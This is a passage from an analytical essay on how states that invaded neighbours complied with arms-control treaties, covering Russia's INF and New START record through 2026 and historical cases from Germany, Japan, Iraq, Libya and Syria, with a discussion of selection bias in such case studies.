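Russia also broke agreements meant to end its wars. In August 2008 it accepted a ceasefire plan under which its forces would return to their pre-war positions, but it kept troops in the separatist regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. In 2014 and 2015 it signed the Minsk agreements on the Donbas, which neither Russia nor Ukraine fully carried out. Putin said the agreements no longer existed two days before the 2022 invasion.

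### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty still banned Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but its inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials noticed worrying Russian activity as early as 2008, according to press reports cited in *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Woolf, 2014). They briefed Congress in late 2011 and raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013. In July 2014, four months after the annexation of Crimea, they publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile.

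The accusation did not name the missile or give any evidence. Kristensen (2014), in *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, tried to identify it from photographs and Russian news reports, and suggested it was a cruise missile fired from the short-range Iskander system. An American official later said this was the wrong missile. Washington eventually identified the missile in question as the 9M729.

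In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the missile's range (Topychkanov, Kile and Davis, *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*). He said Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile ground launcher. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

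Russian officials denied the charge throughout, but their story changed as Washington revealed more. Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017) reports that by 2017 the United States had given Moscow the launcher vehicle's Russian designation, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. The Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed this information as "odd bits and pieces". In late 2018, after avoiding the question for years, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but insisted it could not fly far enough to violate the treaty.

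Russia's most substantial counter-accusation concerned an American missile-defence site in Romania, whose launchers resembled a naval launcher that can fire long-range cruise missiles. The United States replied that the land version was different and had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile. At least one independent American expert argued only that such sites would violate the treaty if the United States equipped them with cruise missiles. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, judged that Russia had probably been violating the treaty and that the United States probably had not.

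The case against Russia rests mostly on secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot fully check it. But the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation independently, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for Russia's long silence about the missile.

Russia could have left the INF Treaty lawfully by giving six months' notice. Putin had warned in 2007 that the treaty would be difficult to keep if other countries built the missiles it banned, and Russian experts took him to mean China, India and Pakistan. Kristensen thought cheating while pretending to comply was far worse than withdrawing. But cheating was more useful to Russia, because the United States kept observing the ban while Russia developed its missile.

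The consequences for Russia were slow and fairly mild. The treaty's dispute commission met in 2016 and 2017 without progress, and Washington imposed sanctions in 2017. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's conduct. Both sides suspended the treaty in February 2019 and it ended that August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The withdrawal was a poor punishment because it removed a ban that Russia no longer wanted to keep. The Federation of American Scientists objected that it also left Russia legally free to deploy more of the missiles.

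### New START after Crimea

Russia signed New START in April 2010, twenty months after its war with Georgia, and the treaty took effect in February 2011. By February 2018, Russia and the United States could each have no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those in reserve.

Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty combined declarations with on-site inspections. Each side declared its totals twice a year and, in between, told the other when missiles entered or left service. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. On up to ten of these, the host first declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at a base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads.

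This is a spot check, but repeating it makes a lie more likely to be exposed. If a host lied about one missile in every ten and inspectors chose one missile at random each time, a single inspection would have a 10 percent chance of exposing the lie, and ten inspections about a 65 percent chance.

The Crimea crisis put these inspections in doubt for less than a week. On 8 March 2014 unnamed Russian Defence Ministry officials told Russian media that they were ready to stop receiving inspectors. They called Western threats over Ukraine a case of force majeure, an unexpected event beyond the host's control, which was the treaty's only ground for cancelling an inspection. On 12 March Anatoly Antonov, a deputy defence minister, said that Russia did not plan to stop the inspections. Each side carried out 56 inspections between 2011 and 14 March 2014. Arms Control Today reported that each carried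 out another later that month, while Western governments were imposing sanctions.

Russia met all three New START limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, in the fourth year of the Donbas war. It had to give up little to do so. When the treaty took effect, Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, and 1,537 deployed warheads, just below the limit of 1,550. It exceeded only the third limit, with 865 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers against a maximum of 800. The United States exceeded all three limits, according to figures in Topychkanov and colleagues, and had to cut its launchers and bombers from 1,124 to 800. The treaty therefore benefited Russia by limiting a larger American force.

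The limits still had some meaning for Russia. Its declared warheads fell to 1,420 in September 2018 but were back up to 1,549 by September 2022, one below the maximum. Russia was probably paying attention to the limit, and might well have deployed more warheads without it.

American officials found Russia in compliance with New START for years while accusing it of breaking other agreements. The Washington Times (2020) reported that in June 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the US arms control envoy, listed nine major compliance failures and said that New START was the only positive finding. He described the failures as "invasions of countries, assassination attempts" and the destruction of a treaty more than thirty years old. Billingslea was treating Russia as having one reputation across all its agreements. The Federation of American Scientists replied that a state which cheats on some agreements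 will not necessarily cheat on all of them, and that Russia had a clear interest in limiting American nuclear forces. The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021.

### How the inspections ended

Washington and Moscow had already agreed to pause the inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Talks about restarting them began in mid-2021 but did not succeed. In August 2022, less than six months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States gave notice of an inspection and Russia refused to allow it.

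Moscow's initial explanation had little to do with the war. It said restarting inspections would give the United States "unilateral advantages", and it relied on a clause that let a host temporarily exempt particular facilities. American officials objected that Russia had not named any facilities or any conditions there that would justify an exemption. The treaty's consultative commission was due to discuss the dispute in Cairo on 29 November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, then said it was impossible to discuss nuclear stability while ignoring events in Ukraine.

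On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance with New START, citing the refused inspections and the missed meeting. It was the first time the United States had accused Russia of breaching the treaty, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*. Washington still thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and an American official called both breaches "easily remedied", as the Arms Control Association reported.

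Three weeks later Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and on 28 February it stopped sending data and notifications. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms talks. He later said Russia would keep to the numerical limits.

The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid, but responded by withholding its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, and by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. It continued to notify Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which remained in force between the two countries. By mid-2023 the treaty still limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, but neither country was inspecting the other's arsenal or reporting its own warhead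 numbers.

### Counting warheads without inspectors

The loss of inspections made Washington less certain about small breaches of New START's limits, but not about large ones. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024, American officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but they thought it had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. They called this a serious compliance concern, but did not find that Russia's breaches of the treaty threatened American national security.

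Inspections would have given the State Department a declared total to start from and a way to check it one missile at a time, though the department acknowledged that they would not have removed all doubt. When Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, loading two more onto missiles would have put it over the limit, and no satellite could reliably have detected that.

Independent analysts had even less information. In January 2026 the specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) considered whether Russia's arsenal could fit under the limits. The doubt was about the R-36M2, an old heavy missile that carries ten warheads. If all the R-36M2s were still in service and fully loaded, Russia's land-based missiles alone would carry about 1,370 warheads, and the submarine missiles would take the total well past the limit of 1,550. The site estimated that the R-36M2s were no longer deployed.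 If their silos were empty, the number of launchers would be close to the 540 that Russia declared in 2022. This supports Russia's claim to have stayed within the limits, but it depends on the assumption that the silos are empty, which an inspector could have checked in a day.

New START could not be extended a second time. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea. By January, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he was saying "If it expires, it expires" and promising a better agreement. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply to Putin's offer. Six days later Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would observe the old limits only as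 long as the United States did.

An American official said that month that he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits. Another pointed out that the United States could deploy weapons it held in reserve if the president ordered it. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, accused Washington of preparing to deploy them, but conceded that it had not announced any increase in warheads, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). In August Kommersant's *Россия и США полгода живут без контроля над вооружениями* (2026) reported that Russia was maintaining its moratorium.

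Both sides may therefore have stayed within New START's limits for the first six months after it expired, but the evidence comes from statements by interested governments. Neither side has exchanged data or admitted inspectors, so a modest increase by either could have gone unnoticed. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate before the treaty expired that Russia could get ahead in a race to add warheads if Washington started one. If she is right, Russia could have added warheads quickly but has apparently not done so on a large scale.

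### Conventional, chemical and biological weapons

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Russia openly stopped carrying it out in December 2007, eight months before the war with Georgia, and formally withdrew in November 2023. The United States suspended its own obligations a month later, arguing that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty, amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances.

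Russia also stopped sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a political agreement among European and North American states meant to make surprise attacks harder. It has provided no annual data on its forces since December 2021. Ukraine used the document's risk reduction procedure in February 2022, shortly before the invasion, but Russia did not take part.

Russia's record on chemical weapons is worse, because it denied what it was doing. In September 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 someone poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in Russia with an agent of the same family.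 Moscow denied responsibility for both attacks. The inspectors had verified the destruction only of what Russia declared, and an assassination requires very little nerve agent.

*U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reported that the United States had found Russia in breach of the chemical weapons treaty for its conduct in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. In May 2024 the United States added that Russian forces had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a weapon. International inspectors later found tear gas in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front, but did not say who had used it. Russia denied these charges too.

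The accusation about biological weapons is older. American officials assess in the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) that Russia absorbed the secret Soviet biological programme instead of dismantling it, and still has an offensive programme. The public evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, consisting mainly of costly renovations at a military institute that once worked on viral weapons, incomplete declarations, and a law against disclosing information about the Soviet programme. This is suspicious, but a government with a defensive programme and an embarrassing past might do the same. As in Soviet times, no inspectors have the right to check.

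### What the wars changed

The simplest explanation for this record is that Russia keeps an arms treaty as long as the treaty suits it, whether or not it is invading a neighbour. This explanation can easily become circular, because one can always say afterwards that a broken treaty had stopped suiting Russia. In these two cases, however, some independent evidence supports it. New START required far larger cuts from the United States than from Russia, and Putin had complained about the INF Treaty seven years before Washington publicly accused him of violating it. Russia's promises to keep the New START limits after 2023 are also consistent with this explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy is probably right that Moscow wanted to restrain the United States, but most governments sign arms treaties to restrain the other side.

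Russia ended verification even though it still wanted a cap on American warheads in 2022 and had accepted inspectors as part of the deal for more than a decade. The war gave it two reasons to stop. It could use inspections as leverage, as Putin's demand that Washington abandon Ukraine showed, and it may also have come to see them as dangerous. In the speech announcing the suspension, Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts a refusal of this kind. But Putin would have had reason to cite this danger even if he mainly wanted leverage.

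Inspectors had been absent since March 2020 because of the pandemic, so it is impossible to know whether Russia would have expelled them in the first weeks of the invasion. The war may only have prevented their return, but either way the treaty was left without inspections.

The annexation of Crimea did some harm to arms control, although inspections continued. In October 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium from weapons. It complained about a change in the American method of disposal, but it also demanded an end to the sanctions over Ukraine, compensation for the damage they had caused, and a smaller American military presence in the newer NATO countries. American officials had found no sign that Russia was violating the agreement. Russia was thus using an arms agreement it had kept to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine six years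 before it closed its missile bases to inspectors.

In Russia's record since 1991, invasions predict open withdrawal from treaties better than they predict secret violations. The missile programme that broke the INF Treaty probably began no later than the war with Georgia, and any biological programme dates from Soviet times, so the invasions of Ukraine cannot have caused either. Russia refused nuclear inspections within six months of the 2022 invasion and suspended New START within a year. The main exception is its use of chemical agents in Ukraine, which had a motive in the fighting itself. One state and a handful of treaties cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that other parties to a treaty with an invader should prepare for their inspectors to lose access, even if they have no reason to think the invader is hiding weapons.

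### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Putin, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace". In the short text published by Xinhua (*Full text*, 2026), they repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also called for reform of the United Nations and larger supplies of fuel. The International Criminal Court has a warrant out for Putin's arrest, and the declaration said that international courts must respect the immunity of state officials.

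The peace declaration released by Trump, Xi and Putin contains no limit on any weapon, no timetable for the dialogue and no provision for verification. Trump has wanted a nuclear treaty with Russia and China since his first term, but China has always refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but the declaration does not mention AI. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

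The Shenzhen declaration does not mention Ukraine. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, contrasts this with the statement from the 1987 Reagan–Gorbachev summit, which named Afghanistan while Soviet troops were still there. That summit also produced the INF Treaty. The declaration requires so little that Russia could hardly violate it. On Guzman's account, Russia would therefore earn no trust by keeping it. On 5 December, Lavrov told a forum in Doha that reviving the old arms control agreements with Washington would hardly be useful (Kommersant, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*, 2026).

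## Other states that invaded neighbours: Germany, Japan, Iraq, Libya and Syria

Moscow negotiated most of its arms treaties as Washington's equal. Other states with bad records have had less choice over their terms. Germany and Iraq each cheated both on terms forced on them and on terms they chose, which counts against the idea that states cheat only on imposed terms.

| State | Use of force | Arms commitment | Why the state accepted it |
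|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Czech lands and Poland, 1939 | Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Allied threat to resume the war |
| Germany | As above | Naval agreement with Britain, 1935 | Free negotiation |
| Japan | Manchuria, 1931 | Washington and London naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Free negotiation |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Kuwait, 1990 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1969 | Free choice |
| Iraq | As above | UN disarmament terms, 1991 | Defeat and sanctions |
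| Libya | Chad, 1973 to 1987 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1975 | Free choice |
| Libya | As above | Renunciation of banned weapons, 2003 | Negotiation under sanctions |
| Syria | Lebanon, 1976 to 2005 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013 | Threat of American air strikes |

### Germany between the wars

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, submarines, tanks and poison gas. Germany began violating these terms under the democratic governments of the 1920s, years before Hitler took power. German officers trained pilots at a secret school in the Soviet Union from 1925 and tank crews at another from 1929, and the navy paid a firm in The Hague to keep designing submarines. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian and a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, exposed the military cooperation with Moscow. The Allies still withdrew their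 inspectors from Germany the next month.

Germany began secretly violating its treaty commitments more than a decade before it invaded its neighbours. Anyone who judged Germany by its use of force when it joined the League of Nations in 1926 would have missed these violations.

Hitler made rearmament public in March 1935, when he announced an air force and conscription. Britain, France and Italy condemned him in April. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 percent the size of Britain's, with a larger share for submarines. British officials expected Germany to build ships whatever Britain did, and thought a limit was better than no limit. Blandford argues that governments find it harder to unite against a violator once they stop seeing violations as a sign of threat, and cites the decay of the Treaty of Versailles as an example.

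In May 1935, Hitler promised to honour every treaty Germany had signed freely. He specifically named the Locarno treaty of 1925, which guaranteed Germany's western borders and barred German troops from the Rhineland. Ten months later, he sent troops there.

Germany stayed well below the overall ceiling in its naval agreement with Britain, mainly because its shipyards could not build faster, but it lied about the size of individual ships. It told Britain that the battleship Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced about 41,700. Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, announced at 26,000 tons each, displaced about 32,000. On 28 April 1939, six weeks after occupying Prague, Hitler denounced the naval agreement, although it was permanent under its own terms. He denounced Germany's non-aggression pact with Poland the same day and invaded Poland in September.

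### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships, against 525,000 each for Britain and the United States. Japan's leaders accepted the lower limit because they could not afford a naval arms race with the Americans, but many naval officers hated the terms. Prime Minister Hamaguchi pushed through the London treaty, which extended the limits to smaller warships, and a nationalist shot him a few months later.

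In September 1931 Japanese army officers blew up a section of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese and seized the region without the cabinet's approval. The United States refused to recognise the conquest. The League of Nations condemned it, and Japan left the League. The United States and Britain nevertheless stayed in the treaties that limited the size of their navies and Japan's, and Japan went on observing most of the limits until 1936.

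Japan did cheat on a small scale. The Washington treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, and by later estimates the Myoko class of the late 1920s displaced between 11,000 and 12,000. Japan announced the cruisers Mogami and Mikuma, finished in 1935, at 8,500 tons each, but they displaced about 11,000. Together, the two ships exceeded their announced tonnage by roughly 5,000 tons, about 5 percent of Japan's total allowance for light cruisers.

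In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. Japanese designers were already working on the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit. Japan went to great lengths to hide the ship's size, but it broke no treaty by laying the keel in November 1937, because the limits had expired. Britain had used the notice period to prepare, and laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could.

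Like Russia's invasions, the seizure of Manchuria was therefore reasonable evidence that Japan might openly leave the naval treaties, but poor evidence that it would secretly cheat on them. The army had seized Manchuria while the navy was carrying out the treaties, so in the early 1930s different people were responsible for the invasion and for treaty compliance. By 1936 the officers who wanted no limits had also won the argument inside the navy.

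### Iraq inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty early and by choice. Membership helped it buy reactors and fuel from France, and in return it let inspectors check the nuclear material it declared. In June 1981, nine months after Iraq invaded Iran, Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then put far more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors kept visiting the country's main nuclear centre but discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 war. This failure led governments to widen the inspectors' powers.

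Iraq broke the ban on chemical warfare much more openly. It had accepted the ban in 1931 by joining the Geneva Protocol. From 1983 it used mustard gas and later nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in 1988 it gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja. The Security Council condemned the attacks but imposed no penalty, and several of its members kept helping Iraq because they did not want Iran to win. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, could reasonably conclude that being caught had few consequences for him.

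Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 also led directly to a new attempt at cheating. Expecting an American attack, the government ordered a crash programme to make one nuclear bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. The war had made a bomb more valuable and left Iraq with little to lose by cheating. The bombing in January 1991 stopped the programme.

### Disarmament without proof

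After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, along with any missile that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Sanctions would stay until inspectors were satisfied. Saddam first tried to hide much of what he had. According to the American-led team that later searched the country, quoted in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*, he chose at the outset to conceal the whole nuclear programme.

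In the summer of 1991, as inspectors closed in, Iraqi officials secretly destroyed most of the weapons they had not declared. They invited no witnesses and kept poor records, which left Iraq without the best evidence that the weapons were gone.

Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. That August Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents that it claimed to have just found on a chicken farm. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered all the weapons destroyed. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney cited the defection as a reason not to rely on inspections, but did not mention that Kamel had said he ordered the weapons destroyed.

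*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why the Iraqi leadership did not confess. Each new revelation proved that earlier declarations had been false, which made it less likely that the sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place. The leadership also had trouble controlling its officials, so what inspectors found could differ from what it had decided. A state that has lied may therefore have no believable way to start telling the truth, especially if it doubts that the other side will ever accept the answer.

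### The mistake of 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them. They also judged that it had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had little fresh information, and much of what they had came from unreliable informants.

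Where intelligence agencies lacked evidence, they relied on Iraq's past behaviour. They had underestimated its nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. They knew that Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, so they read its denials as more lies. They also assumed that weapons nobody could account for still existed. For example, an Iraqi air force document indicated that the air force had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in the war with Iran, whereas Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, warned the Security Council not to jump to the conclusion that this material existed, though he did not rule it out.

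A gap like that can mean hidden bombs or bad bookkeeping by an air force at war. Obstruction was just as ambiguous because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, even a disarmed Iraq had reason to keep inspectors away from the sites that protected Saddam. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about showing weakness to Iran than about the American reaction. Many officials treated even the inspectors' failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well, so no inspection result could have changed their minds.

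UN inspectors gathered better evidence before the war. They returned in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that slightly exceeded the range limit. Iraq began to destroy the missiles. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

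The Iraq Survey Group could then search the defeated country freely and question its captured leaders, which no inspectors had been able to do before. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Charles Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*. Its first head, David Kay, resigned in January 2004 and said that the prewar assessments had been "almost all wrong", The Washington Times (2004) reported. His successor, Duelfer, told the Senate that October that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war, according to Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The group found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. American troops found several thousand more over the following years, all made before 1991.

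Duelfer could not rule out that something had left Iraq before the war, and RFE/RL quotes him as saying only that in his judgment no stocks remained. Nothing found since has contradicted him.

The survey group concluded that Saddam had never given up the intention to make chemical weapons again once sanctions ended. Duelfer, quoted by the Acronym Institute, called the disarmament a "tactical retreat". Anyone judging by Saddam's record would thus have been right about his intentions but very wrong about the weapons he had, because sanctions and inspections had constrained him. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* credits the UN inspections with helping to persuade him to get rid of the weapons. The disarmament terms had been highly effective even though Iraq had violated its duty to disclose for years.

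Scholars dispute how far this mistake caused the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the scholarship into a security school, which holds that the United States mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. Scholars writing on the blog Duck of Minerva side with the security school and emphasise the fear of an Iraqi nuclear bomb. If the hegemony school is right, more careful reasoning might not have prevented the invasion. But the intelligence agencies were still wrong about Iraq's weapons, and so were agencies in countries that opposed the war.

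### Libya

Libya occupied a strip of northern Chad in 1973 and fought there on and off until Chadian forces routed its army in 1987. In 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded the strip to Chad, and Libya withdrew within months. Under the same leader, Muammar Gaddafi, Libya was meanwhile breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty by secretly buying uranium enrichment equipment and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

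Libya approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli, and in December Libya announced that it would give up all its banned weapons. Supporters of the Iraq war said that it had frightened Gaddafi into disarming. Others pointed out that he had been trying for years to escape sanctions. Either way, the disarmament was largely real. Libya shipped its nuclear equipment to the United States and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs. Washington lifted most of its sanctions.

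After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared a further stock of mustard gas that he had hidden, including several hundred loaded artillery shells. The stock was small compared with what he had given up, but the shells were ready to fire, while the gas he had declared was in storage containers and the bombs he had declared were empty.

NATO aircraft helped the rebels in Libya in 2011. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. The eight years between the deal and the bombing make a deliberate plan unlikely, but a government deciding whether to disarm might well draw the same conclusion.

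### Syria

Syria is the least clear of the five cases because its troops entered Lebanon in 1976 at the request of the Lebanese president, who was losing a civil war. They stayed for 29 years, and the occupation continued after the invitation had ended.

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) recounts that Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under Russian and American pressure. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023), which carries out the convention's inspections. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* noted at the time that this was a third more than outsiders had assumed. The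 last of the declared stockpile, some 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, went to a treatment plant in Texas, The Jordan Times reported. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

Syria's declaration was larger than anyone expected, but it was incomplete. By October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, each time admitting to something it had left out. President Bashar al-Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, lists a sarin attack in 2017 and a chlorine attack in 2018, both of which the United States answered with air strikes. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did nothing. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, more than seven years after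 it joined.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs, along with materials for making sarin, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta (United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Assad had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Of the 26 discrepancies inspectors had raised since 2014, 19 were still open.

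Russia, Assad's long-time ally, disputes the findings and accuses the OPCW of politicising its work, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). Although Syria's new rulers have an interest in discrediting Assad, OPCW inspectors took part in the searches, and laboratory analysis of samples from buried barrels at another site detected chemical warfare agents. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports.

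Syria's change of government mattered a great deal, as Brewster would expect, but goodwill has not been enough to ensure compliance. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the inspectors asked the government to leave them in place. When a team arrived in January 2026 the cylinders had gone, and officials said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them a month before (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)). The government opened an investigation. This may well be the kind of breach that Chayes and Chayes blame on weak capacity, since Syria says it has neither the money nor the experts for the job. Its ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect ever to have a fully accurate declaration.

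### The trouble with famous cases

All five of these states cheated on an arms commitment, but they may be the usual examples because they cheated. Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would evade limits on AI and cite two precedents, Germany under Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security agreements, and it includes Syria because it looked for a case of non-compliance with each. Studying such cases is a sensible way to learn how agreements fail, but it cannot show how often they fail. If 50 invaders had joined arms treaties and ten had cheated, a writer who picked examples from the ten would find cheating every time, although the true rate was 20 percent.

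A fair sample would include every state that used force against a neighbour, whether or not it broke its arms treaties. It would include Indonesia, which ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1979 while occupying East Timor; Turkey, which ratified it in 1980, six years after invading Cyprus; and Vietnam, which joined in 1982 while its army was in Cambodia. Inspectors have not found any of the three secretly building a nuclear bomb. None of them was obviously trying to get one, so the treaty may not have restricted them much, but the same is true of most members that never invaded anybody.

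The sample would also need peaceful states that broke their commitments or openly withdrew from them. Romania refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, yet in 1985 its scientists secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in breach of its inspection agreement. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium four years earlier without telling inspectors. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, none of which had invaded a neighbour since the end of the Cold War, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia.

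Even a complete list of cases would not separate the effect of an invasion from the effects of what usually follows it. Defeat put Germany and Iraq under terms that few governments would accept freely, and sanctions or threats pushed Libya and Syria into similar terms. States in that position have more reason to cheat, but they also face more inspectors. Japan, which negotiated its limits and had not lost a war, cheated least of the five and gave proper notice before leaving its treaty commitments, though one case cannot show that its different circumstances were the reason.

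The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because some states' violations are more likely to be discovered than others'. The full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme became known only because Iraq lost a war, and Libya's shells and Syria's bombs were found because rebels overthrew the governments that had hidden them. Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam have never had to open their military stores to a victorious enemy, so any similar violations there would be less likely to have been discovered.

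## The records of China and the United States

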